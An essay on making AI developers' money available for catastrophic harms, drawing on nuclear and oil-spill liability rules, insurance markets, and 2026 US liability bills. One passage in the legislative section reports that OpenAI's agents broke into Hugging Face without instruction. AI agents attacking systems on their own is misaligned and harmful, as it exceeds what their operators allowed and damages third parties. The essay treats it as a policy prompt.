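When states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, energy groups put many nuclear plants into subsidiaries. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, found that 11 limited liability companies owned 31 of the country's 103 reactors. Entergy put four reactors in four separate companies, while Exelon held twelve in one. The worry was that such a company might be unable to pay what the Act required after an accident, and that its parent's assets would be out of reach.

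The Act provides money in two layers. The first is ordinary liability insurance, which each site must carry up to the most that private insurers will sell. The second is paid only if an accident causes more damage than the insurance covers. The owners of every reactor in the country must then share the excess, up to a maximum for each reactor, through payments called retrospective premiums.

| | 2004 | Since January 2024 |
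|---|---|---|
| Insurance for each site | $300 million | $500 million |
| Most that each reactor's owner pays after an accident | $95.8 million | $158 million |
| Most that it pays in one year | $10 million | about $25 million |
| Both layers together | about $10 billion | about $16 billion |

No American accident has reached the second layer. The worst, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to $70 million in claims. The second layer would pay out slowly. In 2004 an owner could spread its $95.8 million per reactor over nearly ten years, so all 103 reactors would have raised only about $1 billion a year. The industry owes nothing beyond the two layers. Congress has promised to consider further compensation, but victims have no right to it.

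Separate companies matter mainly for the second layer, because an insurer pays the first whether or not the plant's owner has any money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, treated these companies like any other owner. When it granted or transferred a licence, it reviewed their finances to see whether they could run the plant safely and eventually dismantle it. Officials reasoned that a company able to afford both could probably afford the retrospective premiums too, but they did not examine in depth whether it could. As proof, they accepted a copy of the owner's signed promise to pay. Entergy had asked the regulator to accept this in the late 1990s, and the regulator agreed without writing the change into its rules.

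The insurers were more demanding. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of 50 insurance companies, would collect the retrospective premiums and had to cover up to $30 million a year itself if owners defaulted. It required every limited liability company to provide a letter in which a parent or affiliate with enough assets guaranteed the payments. An official told GAO that this was good business practice. The regulator found the result reassuring and commented that GAO agreed the plants' owners could probably pay, but GAO replied that it had taken no position on that.

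A mortgage lender wants a subsidiary kept separate from its parent so that it doesn't have to share the building with the parent's creditors. Nuclear insurers wanted parent companies to sign letters guaranteeing their subsidiaries' retrospective premiums, because otherwise the insurers might have to collect from a company whose only reactor no longer worked. Lawmakers could give AI insurers the same reason to seek a parent's guarantee by making them pay when a developer's subsidiary defaults. The nuclear letters covered only the retrospective premiums, though, so a parent promised at most $95.8 million per reactor for each accident.

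European law puts more of the financial burden of a nuclear accident on the operator of the plant where it happens. Under a treaty revision that took effect in 2022, nuclear operators in the UK and much of western Europe must have insurance or other security for at least €700 million.

### Tankers after the *Exxon Valdez*

Congress tried a simpler condition after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, most ships of more than 300 gross tons need a certificate of financial responsibility to use American ports. To get one, the owner or operator must show that it could pay for a spill up to the ship's liability limit, using insurance, a bond, a guarantee or its own assets. The Coast Guard can turn away or detain a ship without a certificate.

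Claimants can also demand payment directly from the guarantor. Up to the limit, this removes most of the advantage of putting each ship in its own company, because the guarantor can pay even if the company has no money.

The mutual insurers that cover most of the world's ships refused to provide these guarantees, partly because they objected to direct claims. Shipowners warned that tankers could not enter American ports once the rules applied to them at the end of 1994. New specialist guarantors appeared in time, and oil shipments continued. An insurer's refusal to cover a new risk on a legislature's terms is therefore only weak evidence that no other firm will cover it.

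The amounts were small compared with the cost of a bad spill. The limit for a large tanker started at $1,200 per gross ton. For a ship the size of the *Exxon Valdez*, that would have been about $114 million, while Exxon spent more than $2 billion on the clean-up. A federal fund, financed mainly by a tax on oil, covers part of the difference. An owner loses the limit if gross negligence or a breach of safety rules caused the spill, but the certificate still secures only the limited amount. A one-ship company could therefore owe billions while its guarantor is liable for only a few hundred million.

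### Four ways to put money behind a model

Suppose a law required $10 billion to be available to pay for harm caused by each frontier model. The table shows how four versions of that law would divide the hospitals' $20 billion judgment. In the industry pool version, five developers, including the one at fault, would each pay up to $2 billion.

| Condition (illustrative, $ billion) | Subsidiary pays | Insurer pays | Parent pays | Rivals pay | Victims lose |
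|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 19.5 |
| Minimum capital | 10 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 9.7 |
| Compulsory insurance | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9.8 |
| Parent guarantee | 0.2 | 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Industry pool | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2 | 8 | 9.5 |

Victims recover about half of their money under any of these conditions. The conditions differ much more in what they cost and in how careful they make the owner.

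Minimum capital gives the parent a reason to be careful, because it would lose $10 billion of its own money. In the earlier example of safety programmes, that potential loss is enough to justify the $50 million programme. But if the subsidiary keeps the $10 billion in government bonds at 4% and the group could have earned 10% elsewhere, the requirement costs $600 million a year, a fifth of the model's $3 billion revenue. A group with three models in three companies would have to lock up $30 billion, so the rule would discourage developers from putting each model in its own company. The law would also have to keep the money in a protected account. Otherwise the subsidiary could spend it on renting computers, and at the rent in Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, it would run out in eight months.

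A parent guarantee gives the parent the same reason to be careful without tying up cash. A group worth $500 billion could sign one for almost nothing. But the guarantee's value depends on the parent's finances when victims claim, and the disaster may have ruined the parent too. A regulator could require weaker groups to provide a bank's letter of credit. Victims should also be able to enforce the guarantee themselves. The nuclear letters did not allow this because they were promises to the insurer. A guarantee with no upper limit would have much the same effect as controller liability.

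Compulsory insurance provides outside money to cover losses and gives the insurer a reason to prevent them. With the basic safety programme, which leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe, a $10 billion policy would cost the insurer an average of $100 million in claims. With the $50 million programme, which halves the risk, it would cost $50 million. If the premium reflected the difference, the owner would save $50 million in premiums by spending another $40 million on safety. But if the insurer couldn't tell the two programmes apart and charged the same for both, the owner would have no reason to pay for the better one and might be less careful than it would be without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard.

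The terms of the insurance policy matter as much as the amount it covers. To help the hospitals, the policy would have to let them claim directly from the insurer, cover criminal and state-sponsored misuse, reserve its coverage limit for one model, and stay in force for some years after the developer retires that model.

An industry pool resembles the second nuclear layer. Friedman's version, shared residual liability, would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one cannot. Friedman expects this to give them a reason to watch each other's safety work, as it would for the rivals in the table, who have $8 billion at stake. But the nuclear industry spreads the cost over about 95 reactors, while there are only a handful of frontier developers, and the same disaster might leave some of them struggling.

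Single-model subsidiaries would make such a pool work badly. The responsible subsidiary can't pay, so the rivals owe $8 billion while the subsidiary's parent, worth $500 billion, pays $2 billion. A developer that expected its rivals to pay most of the bill would have even more reason to put each model in a company with few assets. To avoid that, the law would have to count all the parent group's assets as available to pay before any rival owed anything. It would also have to require each member's parent to guarantee that member's share, or the rivals could let their own subsidiaries default.

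### What insurers cover now

Developers' actual insurance is closer to the illustrative subsidiary's $300 million than to $10 billion. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for the whole company against newer AI risks, though one source thought the true figure was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic had also considered setting aside investors' money to settle large lawsuits.

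Ordinary insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI harms from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, had already drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It would exclude claims arising from almost any use or development of AI.

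Other insurers deliberately sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018, and Armilla, a specialist that works with Lloyd's of London insurers, covers businesses whose AI tools make costly errors. Policies like these mostly protect businesses that use AI against fairly ordinary failures, and their limits are usually tens of millions of dollars at most. After an attack, a hospital's own cyber insurance might help it more than any policy the developer had bought.

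Finding insurers able to lose $10 billion at once may be harder than agreeing on a price, though pricing is the obstacle usually cited. Insurers set most prices from past claims, and there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. In the safety-programme example, the average cost of a $10 billion policy is $200 million with no programme and $10 million with the comprehensive one, so an insurer that could not judge a developer's safety work would be guessing within a twentyfold range. But even $200 million is only 7% of one year's revenue from the model, so a successful developer could afford to be overcharged.

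Nuclear insurers faced a similar problem and sold policies anyway. They model how an accident could unfold and send specialised engineers to inspect the plants (Trout 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*). In 2004 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $400,000 a year, according to GAO. At that price, an insurer breaks even if a site has one full $300 million claim every 750 years, a rate no one could have estimated from past claims. AI insurers would have a harder job because a developer may change its model every few weeks, while a reactor stays much the same for decades.

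### A mutual insurer for frontier AI

Trout would copy more of the nuclear system. Developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law would cap this liability well above what a developer could pay by itself and require insurance for it. Trout doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make anyone more careful. The liability would also be exclusive, so deployers and other businesses would owe nothing for such an event.

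One reason to make the insurance compulsory is that the developers most eager to build a dangerous model may be those that most underestimate the danger. They would ignore a distant risk of being sued but would have to budget for a premium due this year.

In the longer 2025 article, Trout argues for a narrow mandate that would apply to a few major developers and to the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Trout expects much less benefit from insuring routine accidents, since customers already punish those. The ideal insurer would be a single mutual, owned by its policyholders. Trout would not let a developer use a pure captive, an insurer that the developer alone owns. A captive adds no outside scrutiny and little outside money.

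Trout considers having only one insurer an advantage. An insurer with competitors has little reason to pay for safety research that helps them too, and it may lose customers if its inspections are strict. Nuclear plants mostly avoid these problems. The mutual that insures their property requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and passes on what it learns. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs.

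Exclusive liability could leave victims worse off when a developer puts each model in its own subsidiary. Today, victims' best way to reach the parent's money is usually to claim that the parent trained the model carelessly. If the law made only the subsidiary liable, victims would lose that claim and could collect only from the insurance and the subsidiary's cash. To prevent this, the law would have to make the parent liable as well, or require enough insurance that victims wouldn't need the parent's money.

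Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are much more sceptical, and argued in 2025 that cybersecurity shows the limits of using liability and insurance to make AI safe. Their earlier research with Daniel Woods found that insurers often choose the lawyers who manage the response to a data breach, and that these lawyers commonly discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, because victims might use the report in court. If AI insurance developed in the same way, developers might keep fewer of the near-miss records that victims already depend on to prove their claims. Trout acknowledges other failures that sceptics have documented, including superficial inspections and insurers that underprice risks to win customers.

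Trout answers that a monopoly insurer whose customers have to buy from it has no need to underprice or be lenient with them. That is a fair point about competition, but lawyers would still have the same reason to avoid written reports. The developers would also own the mutual and might prefer a lenient one. Nuclear utilities can share safety lessons fairly freely because most of them don't compete closely, whereas AI developers guard their methods. Nuclear insurers also work alongside a regulator that can close a plant. Trout accepts that insurance can't fully replace regulation.

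### The liability proposals of 2026

Most American proposals from 2026 concern when a developer should owe money. For a single-model subsidiary, it matters more whether the law counts the parent as a developer and whether anyone has to show that there is money to pay claims, because a subsidiary with no assets can't pay even if it is strictly liable.

The Future of Life Institute has drafted two model bills for states to adopt, and both deal directly with the parent company. One, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would impose the strict, joint liability for catastrophic harm that the institute has campaigned for. It defines a developer as anyone who directed a very large training run and develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The definition also includes any company that controls such a developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. Control here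 means day-to-day managerial authority over developing, training, testing or releasing AI models.

A parent that trained the model and licensed it to a subsidiary would be liable under this bill. It would qualify through its own training work, and the exception for licensors covers only those without managerial authority. The subsidiary could not escape liability by calling itself a deployer, because the exemption for deployers excludes the developer's affiliates.

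A more determined group could still avoid liability under the bill. It could put training, testing and release into a subsidiary with its own managers, owned by a holding company that only appointed directors and collected profits. The bill treats passive investors as outsiders, so the holding company would owe nothing. The Supreme Court drew roughly this line between owning and operating in *Bestfoods*. Controller liability would cover the holding company, because it depends on who could control the business rather than who ran it from day to day.

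The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* applies the same test to parent companies but also covers smaller harms. It would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, and victims would have to prove a defect. Developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct helped cause the harm would be jointly liable. If the model's company had no assets and its parent fell outside the definition, victims could collect the whole sum from a partly responsible deployer, which might be a small business. The bill would also require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years. If these records were missing, a court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case.

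Neither bill requires insurance, minimum capital or any other proof of funds. Both would work well against a rich parent company that runs its own AI business but poorly against an independent company with few assets.

Several proposals in Congress would also make developers easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would make them liable for defective designs and inadequate warnings (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*). Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a draft, released by Senator Marsha Blackburn in March, that would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes another Senate draft, from September, that would have imposed a duty of care, let the federal government stop releases, and overridden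 state AI laws.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, lawmakers paid more attention to agents that act on their own. In October, Representative Lori Trahan circulated a draft of the CLAIM Act, which covers developers' liability when their agents cause harm. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan for catastrophic AI risks on the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

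The SAFE AI Act would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Its three House sponsors, one of them a Republican, released a discussion draft on 2 December, Targeted News Service reported. Hugging Face could have relied on such a rule, since nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack it. The sponsors' announcement of an earlier outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, but doesn't mention insurance or proof of funds. Penalties go to the government, so they would not compensate Hugging Face.

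A right to sue doesn't provide a subsidiary with any money, and a definition of "developer" that covered only the company offering the model would exclude its parent. California's SB 53 already counts affiliates in determining which developers are large, so Congress would not need to write new language from scratch.

Under a licensing law, the obvious time to check that a developer can cover its liabilities would be when it applies for approval. The nuclear regulator can suspend the licence of a plant that lets its insurance lapse, and the Coast Guard can stop a tanker at the harbour. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, according to Hashim and colleagues. A regulator with that power could withhold approval until the developer produced an insurance policy or its parent company signed a guarantee.

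### Small developers and published weights

Any of these conditions would be easier for Alphabet to meet than for a start-up. A company worth $1 billion can't put up $10 billion in capital, and its parent, if it has one, may be no richer. The company might be able to afford a $100 million premium if an insurer would sell it a policy. Members of an industry pool pay nothing until after an accident, but a small member may then be unable to pay. Trout is not very worried about barriers to entry, arguing that frontier AI will end up with few competitors anyway. That argument is less reassuring for firms that adapt or run someone else's model.

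Lawmakers could set the amount according to how dangerous a model is. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophic harm bill uses a suggested threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, which leaves out most small developers. The threshold is easy to check, but it is a rough guide to danger. A developer could train a model just below it, and as training methods improve, models below it may be able to cause as much harm as models above it do now.

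Developers that publish their models' weights would have the most trouble meeting such conditions, because neither they nor an insurer can control the copies. Under the catastrophic harm bill, a developer that published a frontier model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving any copy or modified version. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, a five-year, $10 billion policy would cost about $500 million on average, for a model the developer had given away. Similarly, under the product liability bill, a developer could not use users' changes as an excuse if it should have known that they would remove the model's safeguards.

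Supporters would say this is justified for a release that nobody can undo. The five-year period would also be longer than Delaware's three-year limit on suing a dissolved subsidiary, though the parent would still be liable if it had trained the model.

The conditions would be hardest to apply to foreign developers. A Chinese company that publishes weights and sells nothing in the United States has no licence to lose and few American assets for victims to seize. The catastrophic harm bill exempts the American businesses that deploy such a model, so the victims would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim against whichever business had used it.
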